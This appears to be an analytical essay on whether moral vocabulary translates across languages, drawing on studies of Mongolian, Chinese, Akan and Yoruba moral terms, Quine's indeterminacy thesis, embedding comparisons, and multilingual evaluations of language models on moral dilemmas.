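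On Humphrey's account, asking Mongolian speakers to classify acts as moral or immoral may miss much of what matters to them, because they also ask what kind of person to become. Her evidence comes from living in Mongolia and talking with people there. She acknowledges that she knows of few cases of someone explaining a decision by citing an exemplar.

People coined the Mongolian compound *yos surtakhuun* early in the Soviet period to translate a European idea that arrived through Russian, but it is now an everyday term. In *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (2019), Berniūnas asked 95 people, mostly students, for examples of either *yos surtakhuun* or its opposite, *yos surtakhuungui*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The most frequent answer was respect for *yos surtakhuun*, at 41%, and disrespect for *yos surtakhuungui*, at 33%.

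The table compares the Mongolian answers for "immoral" with those that Dranseika and colleagues collected. Each percentage is the share of people in that group who named the act.

| American, "immoral" | Lithuanian, *amoralu* | Chinese, *bu daode* | Mongolian, *yos surtakhuungui* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing (82%) | Lying (46%) | Being loud (49%) | Disrespect (33%) |
| Stealing (78%) | Stealing (43%) | Littering (47%) | Lying (16%) |
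| Cheating (42%) | Killing (38%) | Spitting (42%) | Disturbing or burdening others (16%) |
| Rape (40%) | Violence (33%) | Cutting in line (26%) | Being uncultured (14%) |
| Lying (33%) | Bullying (30%) | Cheating (25%) | Spitting, stealing (12% each) |

Only two Mongolians mentioned killing. The Mongolians listed about three items each, compared with five for the Americans, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. Their shorter lists are unlikely to explain why so few mentioned killing, since Americans who named it usually put it first or second.

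Respect also has a broader meaning in Mongolian than in English. Berniūnas includes keeping the environment clean, because many Mongolians believe that the land belongs to spirits whom people should respect. A Mongolian acquaintance told him that lying is also a form of disrespect. If so, respect might explain most of the list, but one person's comment is weak evidence. Older people and herders might also answer differently from students.

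### Character in Akan, Yoruba and other African languages

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Ethics* that many languages of sub-Saharan Africa have no direct equivalent of "ethics" or "morality". When he asked native speakers of several languages how they would say that someone is immoral, most used a word for character.

| Language | Word for character | How speakers use it |
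|---|---|---|
| Akan (Ghana) | *suban* | *Onni suban*, "he has no character", means that he is immoral |
| Ewe (Ghana) | *nonomo* | *Nonomo mele si o* also means "he has no character" |
| Yoruba (Nigeria) | *iwa* | The word means both character and morality, and also being or nature |
| Igbo (Nigeria) | *agwa* | *Onwe ghi ezi agwa* means "he has no morals" |
| Shona (Zimbabwe) | *hunhu* | *Haana hunhu* means "he has no character", although *tsika* means ethics or morality |
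| South Sotho (Lesotho) | *maemo* | *Maemo a mabe* means "he has a bad character" |

The link between morality and character also exists outside Africa. Gyekye points out that the Arabic word for ethics, *akhlaq*, means character, and that the English word "ethics" comes from a Greek word for character.

An Akan speaker who wants to call someone's conduct unethical will almost always say the person has no character. In Twi, the best-known form of Akan, a criticism of an act therefore tends to become a criticism of the person. Akan speakers hold people responsible for their character because they believe character comes from repeated actions. In this view, a person who keeps acting generously becomes generous, and someone with a bad character can reform.

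The Akan and Yoruba words for "person" can also carry a moral judgement. Akan speakers may say of someone cruel or selfish, *onnye onipa*, "he is not a person", and Yoruba speakers have a similar expression. According to Gyekye, the Akan expression means that a human being has fallen short of a moral ideal but keeps all his rights, although in English it would sound like a denial of his humanity. The Shona word *hunhu* has a similar double meaning. It is the Shona form of *ubuntu*, the Zulu and Xhosa word for humanness. Some philosophers have built theories on *ubuntu* that judge conduct by how well it honours relationships between people.

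Harm matters a great deal in Akan ethics, even though the usual expression for "immoral" does not mention it. The expression refers to character but doesn't show what counts as good character. When Gyekye asked traditional thinkers in Akan communities how they knew that an act was good or evil, none of them said that God had decided it. They judged acts by their effects on human welfare, and he lists generosity, honesty, compassion and justice among the things they considered good. Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, also held that Akan morality is logically independent of religion.

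Wiredu and Gyekye disagreed about the Akan concept of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* uses their debate to illustrate how facts about social practices and institutions can help philosophers reconstruct a concept. Such facts would also help clarify the words for character, since a dictionary entry can't show how people treat someone who has "no character".

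The philosopher Barry Hallen, who studied Yoruba usage with J. Olubi Sodipo, found that *iwa* also matters for deciding whom to believe. Yoruba speakers say that they know something (*imo*) only if they have witnessed it themselves. They call what they learn from others *igbagbo*, roughly "belief", which may be true or false. To judge it, a listener considers the speaker's *iwa*, which people infer from what they have seen the speaker do and say.

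Suppose a man says that a neighbour has bought a car but doesn't mention that he only heard this from his cousin. An English speaker might call him careless, but would hardly call him immoral. In Yoruba, how carefully someone explains the source of a claim is evidence of their *iwa*. Hallen describes this care, patience, and speaking and listening well as virtues that help people get accurate information. Translating *iwa* as "morality" would leave much of this out.

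These accounts draw on native speakers and philosophical analysis but don't measure how many people use a word in a particular way. Gyekye also generalises from a few languages to a continent with well over a thousand. Running experiments like the Chinese and Mongolian ones in Twi and Yoruba would show whether "he has no character" makes people think first of theft, rudeness or something else.

### GOOD and BAD as shared meanings

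If many languages have no exact match for "moral", comparing their moral words requires a neutral way to describe meanings. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka proposed using *semantic primes*, meanings that have no simpler definition and that every language can express. She and Cliff Goddard developed a list of about 65, including SOMEONE, DO, KNOW, WANT, FEEL, BECAUSE, NOT, GOOD and BAD.

"Moral", "right" and "wrong" are not on the list. English speakers use "wrong" for both a mistaken answer and bad conduct, but other languages can use a different word for each. In French, an answer is *fausse*, while lying is *mal*. Wierzbicka argues that "right" and "wrong" reflect a particular English history and that many languages have no equivalent words. Speakers of those languages can still say that it is bad to do something.

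Later writers do not always report this view accurately. Berniūnas writes that, according to Wierzbicka, many languages have no words for "right" and "wrong". Dranseika and colleagues say she holds that some languages have no word for "morality" but do have words for "right" and "wrong". Berniūnas's version fits Wierzbicka's list of primes much better.

A paraphrase in primes shows how the method works. The following attempt at *bu daode* draws on the acts that Chinese participants listed:

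1. This someone did something.
2. Other people can feel something bad because of this.
3. This someone did not think about these people before.
4. It is bad if someone does something like this.

These lines describe being loud on a bus, spitting, littering and cutting in line. For the American "immoral", the second line could become "something very bad can happen to someone because of this", which covers killing and rape. The paraphrases differ only in that line, and comparing them doesn't require assuming that either language has the correct concept of morality.

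The first problem is that killing also satisfies all four lines of the Chinese paraphrase, yet most students in Beijing preferred another word for it. Adding a line such as "this is not something very bad" would exclude killing, but 42% of the students called it *bu daode*. A single definition made of yes-or-no conditions can't explain this split, because it gives the same answer every time. Buchtel and colleagues instead assume that people compare an act with typical examples of a category, which allows for borderline cases. A defender of primes could reply that some speakers have the extra line in their definition and others don't.

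It is also hard to know when a paraphrase is correct. Someone else might replace the second and third lines with "people cannot live well with someone like this", which fits the listed acts equally well. New examples could help distinguish the two versions. Suppose a hiker leaves litter in a remote forest and nobody ever sees it. Nobody feels bad because of the litter, so the first version implies that the act is not *bu daode*, but under the alternative it still could be. Researchers would have to ask Chinese speakers about many such cases before they could trust either version.

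A deeper objection is that the primes themselves may not translate exactly. Gyekye translates the Akan word *bone* as "bad" or "evil", but English speakers call milk bad without calling it evil. Wierzbicka's theory allows a word to have other senses as long as one of them matches the prime. This makes the theory difficult to refute, since a linguist can attribute any mismatch to another sense. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that several conflicting translations might fit everything speakers say and do. That possibility was one of Hallen's reasons for studying Yoruba, and it applies to "good" as much as to "moral".

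### From a missing word to a missing concept

The philosopher Edouard Machery draws a much stronger conclusion from missing words. As Dranseika and colleagues report it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the distinction between moral and other norms were a fundamental part of human thought, every language would have words for it, as they do for "ought", "good" and "bad".
2. Some languages have no words for it.
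3. The distinction is therefore not a fundamental part of human thought.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is doubtful, because people can use a category without having a name for it. Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, has no everyday word for "plant", but its speakers use a special counting word for plants, which shows that they treat plants as a group. English has no single everyday word for an older sibling, but English speakers know which of their siblings are older.

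Machery could answer that a distinction as important as morality would have a name. A missing word is therefore some evidence of a missing concept, but weak evidence when researchers can test people's judgements directly. Two experiments did this by asking whether acts were wrong, instead of whether they were "immoral".

In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) gave 266 Mongolian students short stories. Ten of the stories covered harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, the five domains in Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory. Two more described breaches of convention. Students who called an act wrong then said whether it would still be wrong if an authority they respected approved of it, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. The researchers treated a yes to both as the mark of a moral judgement, following a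 tradition that the psychologist Elliot Turiel began.

By this test, 79% of the students who read about a man punching a stranger for fun judged it morally wrong, and 78% said the same of never repaying a friend's loan. Young Mongolians condemn harm and unfairness, even though other Mongolian students rarely mentioned violence when Berniūnas asked about *yos surtakhuungui*. A study that relied on the term alone would have badly underestimated how much they care about harm.

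The researchers report that participants moralised all five of Haidt's domains, but this result covers only those who had already called an act wrong. About half saw nothing wrong with using a picture of the Dalai Lama for target practice, or with marrying a Chinese man and giving up Mongolian citizenship. Of everyone who read the stories, only 40% and 36% respectively passed the full test for these acts, compared with 56% for addressing a professor with the informal "you", which was supposedly only a breach of convention. The experiment therefore shows that these students' moral concerns extended beyond harm and fairness, but not that Haidt's five domains classify those concerns well.

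Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) ran a similar experiment with 566 Chinese participants, mostly students at one university in Shenyang, and avoided the word *daode*. The table shows how many participants judged an act wrong regardless of what respected people or everyone in another country thought of it.

| Act | Type | Condemned it in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a disabled person | Harm | 95% |
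| Killing a squirrel | Harm | 91% |
| Cheating in an exam | Fairness | 72% |
| Spitting | Uncultured behaviour | 87% |
| Cursing | Uncultured behaviour | 67% |
| Being loud on a bus | Uncultured behaviour | 48% |
| Not visiting one's parents | Duty to family | 68% |
| Not having children | Duty to family | 4% |

The high figures for harm show that Chinese speakers can regard an act as seriously wrong without finding *bu daode* the natural word for it. But the difference between Chinese and English involves more than words, because participants condemned spitting about as firmly as killing an animal. Of six possible reasons for condemning an act, how uncultured it seemed best predicted this kind of judgement, ahead of how harmful it seemed. Dranseika and colleagues describe other work in which Chinese participants condemned breaches of convention in this way more often than Americans did.

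Machery may therefore be right that people do not draw the same line between morality and convention everywhere. The evidence comes from how Chinese and Mongolian participants judged spitting and the informal "you", and it would be just as strong if both languages had a perfect translation of "moral". The lack of such a word in a language is a reason to run these experiments, but it can't replace them.

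A dictionary translation doesn't guarantee a shared concept. Mongolian has had a word for "morality" for about a century, but Mongolian speakers still associate it first with respect. Berniūnas concludes that researchers should avoid "moral" in comparisons between cultures and name the specific concern instead, such as a sense of fairness.

### What languages and societies share

In *Human Attribute Concepts* (2014), Gerard Saucier, Amber Thalmayer and Tarik Bel-Bahar searched dictionaries for words that describe people in twelve languages that had developed largely in isolation from one another, including Maasai, Hmong, Inuktitut and Hopi. They found 28 concepts in all twelve. Concepts related to morality and competence were about as widespread as those for basic emotions, which supports Wierzbicka's choice of GOOD and BAD as universal meanings.

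But dictionaries can exaggerate such agreement. Whoever compiled the Maasai dictionary had to choose an English translation for each word, and may have written "good" for a word with a somewhat different range of meaning. A dictionary that translated *bu daode* as "immoral" would make Chinese and English look more similar than they are.

Studies of morality as cooperation compare conduct instead of words. They start from the theory that moral rules exist to solve problems of living together. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where an account showed how people judged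 such behaviour, they judged it good.

This is strong evidence that people in very different societies approve of many of the same things. It fits the Mongolian students' condemnation of the unpaid loan and the Akan thinkers' emphasis on human welfare. But the researchers counted general terms of approval as well as explicitly moral ones, so their results can't show whether a society separates moral approval from other kinds. The results also don't show what people do when two of the seven conflict, such as when helping a relative would mean taking a neighbour's property, and two societies that approve of all seven could make opposite choices in such cases.

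## How much moral meaning survives translation

The Akan expression *onni suban* has no one-word English equivalent, yet the explanation "he has no character, meaning that he is immoral" gives an English reader a fair idea of it. Someone who doubts that moral language can be translated might be making any of three claims:

1. The other language has no single word with the same meaning.
2. Even a long paraphrase would leave out part of the meaning.
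3. Several conflicting translations are equally good, and no fact makes one of them correct.

The studies of Chinese, Mongolian and African moral words support the claim that some moral words have no single-word equivalent in another language, but they don't settle whether paraphrases also fail or whether any translation is uniquely correct. If only the single word is missing, the translation is just longer. If paraphrases also fail, translated tests will always miss some moral questions. If no translation is uniquely correct, researchers sometimes can't tell whether a bad translation changed a model's answer, because they have no correct one to compare it with.

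### Quine's argument that no translation is uniquely correct

Quine defended the third claim with a thought experiment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. A linguist meets someone whose language she does not know at all. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She tests this translation by pointing at other animals and asking "Gavagai?"

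A second linguist writes down "undetached rabbit part" instead. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts, so the speaker's answers fit both translations. To decide between them, the linguists could point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but they would first have to translate "is the same as". If that phrase really means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits the second translation too.

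To get from "the evidence doesn't decide" to "there is nothing to decide", Quine needs a premise about what meaning is:

1. All the facts about what speakers mean are facts about how they are disposed to use and respond to sentences in observable circumstances.
2. Conflicting translations can fit all of those dispositions.
3. Therefore, no fact makes one of the translations correct.

Noam Chomsky replied that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence. Physicists could explain the same observations with different theories, but nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. One translation could likewise be right even if the evidence doesn't show which. Quine answered that once physicists adopt a theory, it settles what they should say about electrons, but two linguists who accept the same complete theory of nature could still translate a speaker differently.

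Quine's answer works only if his first premise is true. John Searle and others object that the premise has an absurd consequence. If behaviour doesn't settle what "gavagai" means, it doesn't settle what "rabbit" means either, so English speakers wouldn't know what they mean by their own words.

A translator has even less evidence for the meaning of moral words than for Quine's "gavagai". Quine's linguist starts with sentences that nearly all speakers accept or reject in the same circumstances, but the Beijing students in the study by Buchtel and colleagues disagreed about whether killing is *bu daode*. The study's results are evidence against translating *bu daode* as "immoral", so they are not an example of Quine's problem, in which rival translations fit all possible evidence.

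Quine accepted that people translate successfully in practice. A linguist chooses "rabbit" because she assumes the speaker sees the world much as she does. Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. McGinn denies in *Determinacy of Translation* that Quine's reasoning applies to moral language at all. Even if Quine is right, researchers have good reason to check their translations, because most bad translations conflict with how people actually speak.

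### Words that describe and evaluate at once

A better argument for the claim about paraphrase concerns *thick concepts*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts these with thin ones such as "bad", which people use to condemn an act but which barely describe it. "Lewd" is thick because calling an act lewd both condemns it and describes it as sexual. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word might agree that a dance is an overt sexual display but refuse to call it lewd.

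The obvious paraphrase of "lewd" is a neutral description plus a verdict, such as "an overt sexual display, and bad for that reason". The philosopher John McDowell argued that paraphrases of this kind fail:

1. If a neutral description covered exactly the acts that people call lewd, an outsider could learn to pick out those acts from the description alone, without understanding what people find wrong with them.
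2. No outsider could do this.
3. Therefore, no neutral description covers exactly those acts.

The second step is plausible. An outsider who knew only "overt sexual display" would have to guess whether a nude statue, a love scene or a dirty joke counts. The paraphrase of *bu daode* in semantic primes faces a similar risk because it consists mostly of description followed by "it is bad". It might fit spitting and littering but lead to the wrong judgement about an act nobody has mentioned yet.

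But McDowell's argument rules out only neutral descriptions. A translator can also use other evaluative words, such as "indecent" or "shameless", give examples, and explain the outlook behind them. The reader needs to understand that outlook but doesn't have to share it. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust short glosses of moral words, but it doesn't show that a long explanation must fail.

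### Comparing thousands of vocabularies

Philosophers' examples can't show how common mismatches are. In 2019 and 2020, two research teams looked for them across much larger vocabularies.

In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) studied 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 language families. They used *colexification*, which occurs when a language has one word for two concepts. The Persian word *ænduh* can mean grief or regret, while the word *dard* in a dialect of Dargwa can mean grief or anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety.

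For each language family, the researchers linked concepts that shared a word and looked for clusters. They then compared the families' clusters using an index that is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance agreement. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. When they kept only the comparisons that were clearly above chance, the averages rose to 0.22 and 0.41. Flaws in the dictionaries should affect colour words too, so they are unlikely to explain why emotion words vary more.

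Pleasantness best predicted an emotion's cluster in 13 of the 19 language families in this analysis, and physical arousal did in the other six. Languages therefore seem to share a broad division between good and bad feelings, even though they group particular feelings differently. There are exceptions, such as some Austronesian languages that use the same word for pity and love.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared how people use words for 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages. They used word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program derives from the contexts in which a word appears, in this case on Wikipedia. For each concept and pair of languages, they did the following:

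1. Find the 100 words closest to the concept's word in one language, among those with a translation in the other.
2. Look up how close the translations of those words are to the concept's word in the other language.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of similarities.
4. Repeat in the opposite direction and average the two correlations.

For example, the English word "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful" and 0.51 to "delicate". For the French equivalents, the similarities are only 0.22 and 0.20. Differences like these lower the alignment score if they change which neighbours are relatively close.

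Numbers, units of time and close relatives had the highest scores, between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "feather" 0.12. These scores are less alarming than they look, because English averaged only 0.53 when the researchers compared it with itself using two different collections of text. The scores also correlated only moderately (0.33) with people's ratings of Dutch and English translations. Colexification explained less than a sixth as much of the variation in those ratings, so Jackson and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about how well words translate.

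Thompson and colleagues found that word meanings aligned more closely between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, even after controlling for geography and shared history. Random errors would not produce this pattern. But they found no clear link with culture for words about emotion and cognition, probably the domains most relevant to moral words.

The two largest comparisons of this kind disagree about abstract words, which include most moral ones. Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared 10,000 words in 35 languages and found that abstract meanings varied more than concrete ones. They attribute the conflict to the earlier study using fewer words and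 looking only at each word's nearest neighbours. In their data, languages mostly agreed on which words belong together but differed in how the groups relate to each other. If moral words follow this pattern, two languages could have similar groups of words for theft and dishonesty but differ in how closely those groups relate to law, religion or manners.

Judging by these studies, dictionary translations of moral words probably match only partly, as those of emotion words do. But none of the studies tested moral vocabulary separately, and they measured which words appear together or share a form, not which acts speakers apply a word to. *Bu daode* and "immoral" could appear in similar sentences about scandals even though people in Beijing and Vancouver disagree about whether spitting is immoral.

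Embeddings are also less accurate for low-resource languages. A program that has seen a Twi word only a few dozen times will place it inaccurately, so the word will align badly with its English equivalent even if the two mean the same thing. Thompson and colleagues excluded languages with poor Wikipedia data from their main analysis. This was sensible, but we can learn little from their main results about the languages with the least data.

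### Concepts as clouds of uses

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, propose a mathematical definition of a concept that does not translate faithfully. They represent it by a *usage cloud*, which has one point for every sentence containing the word. Each point is the activation that a multilingual model produces for the word in that sentence. A translation then becomes a map $\tau$ from the cloud $\Phi_A$ in one language to the cloud $\Phi_B$ in another. A faithful map has to meet two conditions:

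$$\text{(M1)}\quad \lVert \tau(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert < \varepsilon$$

$$\text{(M2)}\quad \frac{1}{|\Phi_A|}\sum_{v\in\Phi_A}\left|\text{rank}_k(v;\Phi_A) - \text{rank}_k(\tau(v);\tau(\Phi_A))\right| < \delta$$

M1 requires the map to send the centre of the first cloud, $\mu_A$, close to the centre of the second, $\mu_B$. M2 requires it to preserve the internal structure, so uses that are close neighbours in the first cloud stay close after translation. The tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the allowed error. A pair of concepts is *unalignable* if no map meets both conditions.

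Hsieh and Lian's main example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work. A manager can say it to staff, a colleague to another colleague, or a customer to a delivery driver, and people also say it ironically. They compare it with the English phrase "good job", which they treat as having no such divisions between uses.

A simplified version puts the four Mandarin uses on a line, with the colleague at 0, the manager at 1, the customer at 3 and the ironic speaker at 8. If "good job" has only one use, every map must send all four points to the same place, which is also the centre of the English cloud, so M1 holds perfectly. But M2 fails because translation changes the neighbour ranks too much. From the colleague's use, the manager's was the nearest neighbour, the customer's the second nearest and the ironic one the third. After translation, all three are equally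 near, so each gets the average rank of 2. The ranks have changed by 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67, and the other three uses give the same result. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.5, so the pair is unalignable.

The result depends heavily on how we describe the English phrase. English speakers sometimes say "good job" ironically, for instance when someone drops a tray. If a quarter of its uses are ironic, a map can send the ironic Mandarin use to the ironic English use and the other three Mandarin uses to the sincere one. The centres still match, but the average change in rank falls to 0.42, so the pair now passes. Hsieh and Lian's diagrams are illustrations, one made with synthetic points, so they can't show which description is more accurate.

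The definition also applies to a pair of expressions, but a translator can translate one expression in several ways. A manager's *xīnkǔ le* could become "thank you all for your hard work", and a customer's could become "thanks for coming out in this weather". The example therefore supports the claim that English has no single matching phrase, but not that English can't convey the meaning. Hsieh and Lian recommend that test-makers write several translations of each item for different situations and allow "no faithful gloss" as an answer.

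They place their view between Quine's and Wierzbicka's because they think indeterminacy affects only certain concepts. But Quine's problem was that too many translations fit the evidence, whereas theirs is that an unalignable pair has no translation that fits well enough.

### What the evidence for unalignable concepts shows

A useful definition doesn't show that many concepts meet it. Most of Hsieh and Lian's evidence concerns how well models handle whole languages:

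- Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences in each of 204 languages. A language's family and its amount of resources predicted translation quality about equally well when translating from English, but the researchers analysed the two separately. Since many language families consist mostly of low-resource languages, family may partly stand in for scarcity.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro solved linguistic puzzles better in some families than others, scoring 0.64 on Turkic languages and 0.29 on Papuan ones. The puzzles' creators note that resources may explain part of this as well.
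- In nine models, activations for Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, were most similar to those for related languages and other low-resource ones. Across 16 languages, distance from Yami had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of text available. Training only the neurons that seemed specific to a language improved translation no more than training random ones.

None of these results comes from measuring the cloud for a moral word, or even for *xīnkǔ le*. They fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models handle a language badly when their training data contains little of it.

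The definition doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it depends on the model that produces the activations. A model that has read little Hausa might produce nearly the same activation for every use of a Hausa word. The word would then fail M2 when compared with English because the model had read too little Hausa, even if the word's uses matched the English ones exactly.

Hsieh and Lian suggest a better test, which they have not yet run, of whether models translate informal text between English and Mandarin worse than formal text. They predict that models will. Both languages have plenty of informal text online, so such a gap would be hard to explain by a scarcity of data. For moral words, researchers could collect clouds of uses for *bu daode* and "immoral" and check whether the uses of *bu daode* about manners have any counterpart in English.

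### Moral categories in Polish translation

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) provides the best evidence that some moral meaning survives. Skórski used a Claude model to translate 51,744 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish for about $200. English-speaking projects had already labelled the posts with Haidt's five moral foundations.

He first used LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages in one space, to measure how similar each post was to its translation. The average similarity was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. He then trained simple classifiers to detect each foundation, once from the English posts and once from the Polish ones. The table shows their AUROC (also called AUC).

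| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

Most gaps are between 0.01 and 0.02, and some are smaller. The Polish classifiers would have done much worse if translation had destroyed most of the moral content, so these results are evidence against the view that moral language barely translates.

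The combined figures make translation look slightly better than it is, though, because a classifier can score well partly by recognising the topic. For example, at least one annotator saw authority in 66% of the posts about the MeToo movement but in only 17.5% of those about a US election. The translator also left hashtags such as #MeToo in English, so a classifier could still use them to identify the topic. Within single topics, where recognising the topic helps less, the gaps were still small, with a median of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.047, for authority in posts about All Lives Matter.

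The classifiers can also miss changes in tone. One Reddit user asked whether he was wrong "for sleeping with her to break them up", and the Polish version used a much coarser verb for sex. A label such as "sanctity" might stay the same, but a Polish reader could think worse of the man than an English reader would. Thick words are prone to this loss because they both describe and evaluate, and a translation can keep the description but change the evaluation.

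### English categories and local ones

Annotators in this experiment labelled the English posts. When a classifier recovers their labels from the Polish translations, the translation has preserved the cues those annotators relied on. This doesn't show that Polish readers would apply the same labels, or that the five foundations cover what Polish speakers care about. Skórski acknowledges that nobody relabelled the posts in Polish.

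In a similar experiment in Mandarin, researchers could translate English posts about killing and stealing, and a classifier might recover the label "immoral" almost perfectly. But it would still have learned the English category. The experiment would not show that many Mandarin speakers reserve *bu daode* ("immoral") for other acts, such as spitting.

The same limitation undermines Skórski's explanation of the authority gap. He attributes it to differences in how Polish speakers express authority rather than to translation errors. But every Polish post was translated from English and kept its English label, so the data contain no independent examples of how Polish speakers write about authority. Cues lost in translation are at least as likely to explain the gap.

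Polish is also a mild test, because neither scarce text nor mismatched moral vocabulary is likely to be a severe problem. Polish has far more text than Swahili or Twi, so a model can translate into it well. Its usual word for "immoral", *niemoralny*, has the same Latin root as the English word, and both languages developed in largely Christian societies. Skórski calls Polish demanding because of its complex grammar, including seven cases, but grammar has little to do with whether moral categories match. Success in Polish makes success in Czech more likely, but is much weaker evidence about Mandarin, where vocabulary differs more, or Twi, where text is also scarce.

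A harder test would start in Twi, with speakers writing posts about people they know and marking those that show someone has no *suban*. Translators would put the posts into English, and English readers would try to identify the marked ones, some given only the word "immoral" and others a full explanation of *suban*. If the explanation removed most of the disagreement between the English readers and the Twi speakers, the missing word would matter much less than the missing context. If a lot of disagreement remained despite careful translations and explanations, that would be much better evidence than any so far that paraphrases can't convey the meaning.

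## Moral judgements that models give in different languages

When people read a moral dilemma in a foreign language, they more often choose the practical option, such as sacrificing one person to save several. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa et al., 2014) describes this pattern, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. The usual explanation, given in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal et al., 2024), is that a foreign language stirs less emotion. Later studies found that the effect is smaller in people who know the foreign language well and varies somewhat with the type of dilemma.

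People don't acquire new values by switching language, so a changed moral judgement alone is weak evidence of different values. A language model's judgement could change for at least three other reasons: the model may understand one language less well, it may have learned different norms from the text in each language, or the translation may have altered the story, for example by replacing a neutral word with a harsh one.

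### Following a stated rule in seven languages

Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B on four dilemmas, one of which asks whether a man should steal a drug. They used English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and at first gave the models no guidance. On one dilemma, GPT-4's usual answer in most of the other languages was the opposite of its English answer. Any of the three causes could explain this difference.

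In the second part, the researchers told the model which value should take priority, for example that loyalty to a friend outranks professional impartiality. The correct answer followed from that instruction, regardless of the values held by speakers of each language. GPT-4 answered correctly 93.3% of the time in English, 88.4% in Spanish, 87.2% in Russian, 79.4% in Arabic, 71.5% in Swahili, 69.9% in Chinese and 62.7% in Hindi.

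Scarce text doesn't fully explain these errors, and different norms don't excuse them. Swahili has by far the least text of the seven languages, yet GPT-4 did worse in Chinese and Hindi than in Swahili. Agarwal and colleagues class Hindi as low-resource, though by its share of the web it is a medium-resource language. They translated the dilemmas and the rules with Google Translate, which may have caused some of the errors.

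The study also separates two kinds of error. *Bias* is how often a model keeps its default answer when the rule requires the other one. *Confusion* is how often it abandons its default answer when the rule supports it. Suppose a model's default answer is that the man should not steal. If it gives this answer in six of ten cases where the rule favours stealing, its bias is 0.6. If it favours stealing in only one of ten cases where the rule forbids it, its confusion is 0.1. This model understands the rule but often keeps its default answer anyway. If a model scored 0.5 on both, its answers would not depend on the rule, probably because it had not understood it.

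GPT-4 had the lowest bias and confusion of the three models. On one dilemma, its confusion was highest in Swahili, which suggests it had trouble understanding the dilemma in that language. But four dilemmas are too few to establish a pattern for any language, and all three models are now old. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the differences reflected culture or poor performance.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

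In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million responses on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers wrote 460 short scenarios in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They worded the question so that models would usually have to pick one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man.

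The scenarios test six preferences: humans over animals, more lives over fewer, women over men, young over old, fit over unfit, and high social status over low. For each preference $i$, the researchers compared the share of human choices that favoured the first group, $p_{h,i}$, with the model's share, $p_{m,i}$:

$$\text{misalignment} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}(p_{h,i} - p_{m,i})^2}$$

A score of 0 is a perfect match, and the worst possible score is $\sqrt{6}$ (about 2.45). Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the human responses, at 0.55, and GPT-4o Mini was furthest away, at 1.45. For each model, the researchers checked whether misalignment in a language was related to how many people speak it. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was significant. They concluded that the models were not biased against low-resource languages.

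This test can't show whether models do worse in low-resource languages, because it uses the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of text, and the two are only loosely related. Its result therefore may not conflict with the steep fall in refusals in those languages, although it seems to.

Guessing can also produce a good misalignment score. If people favour the first group 70% of the time on all six preferences, a model that always sides with this majority would score $\sqrt{6} \times 0.3$, or 0.73. A model that chooses at random would score $\sqrt{6} \times 0.2$, or 0.49, which is better than any of the 19 models scored. A model that cannot read Burmese might therefore look well aligned in Burmese. The same model would do badly in a refusal test, because a guess or a garbled reply is not a refusal. GPT-4o Mini scored worst largely because it rarely varied its choices; for instance,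 it always spared humans over animals.

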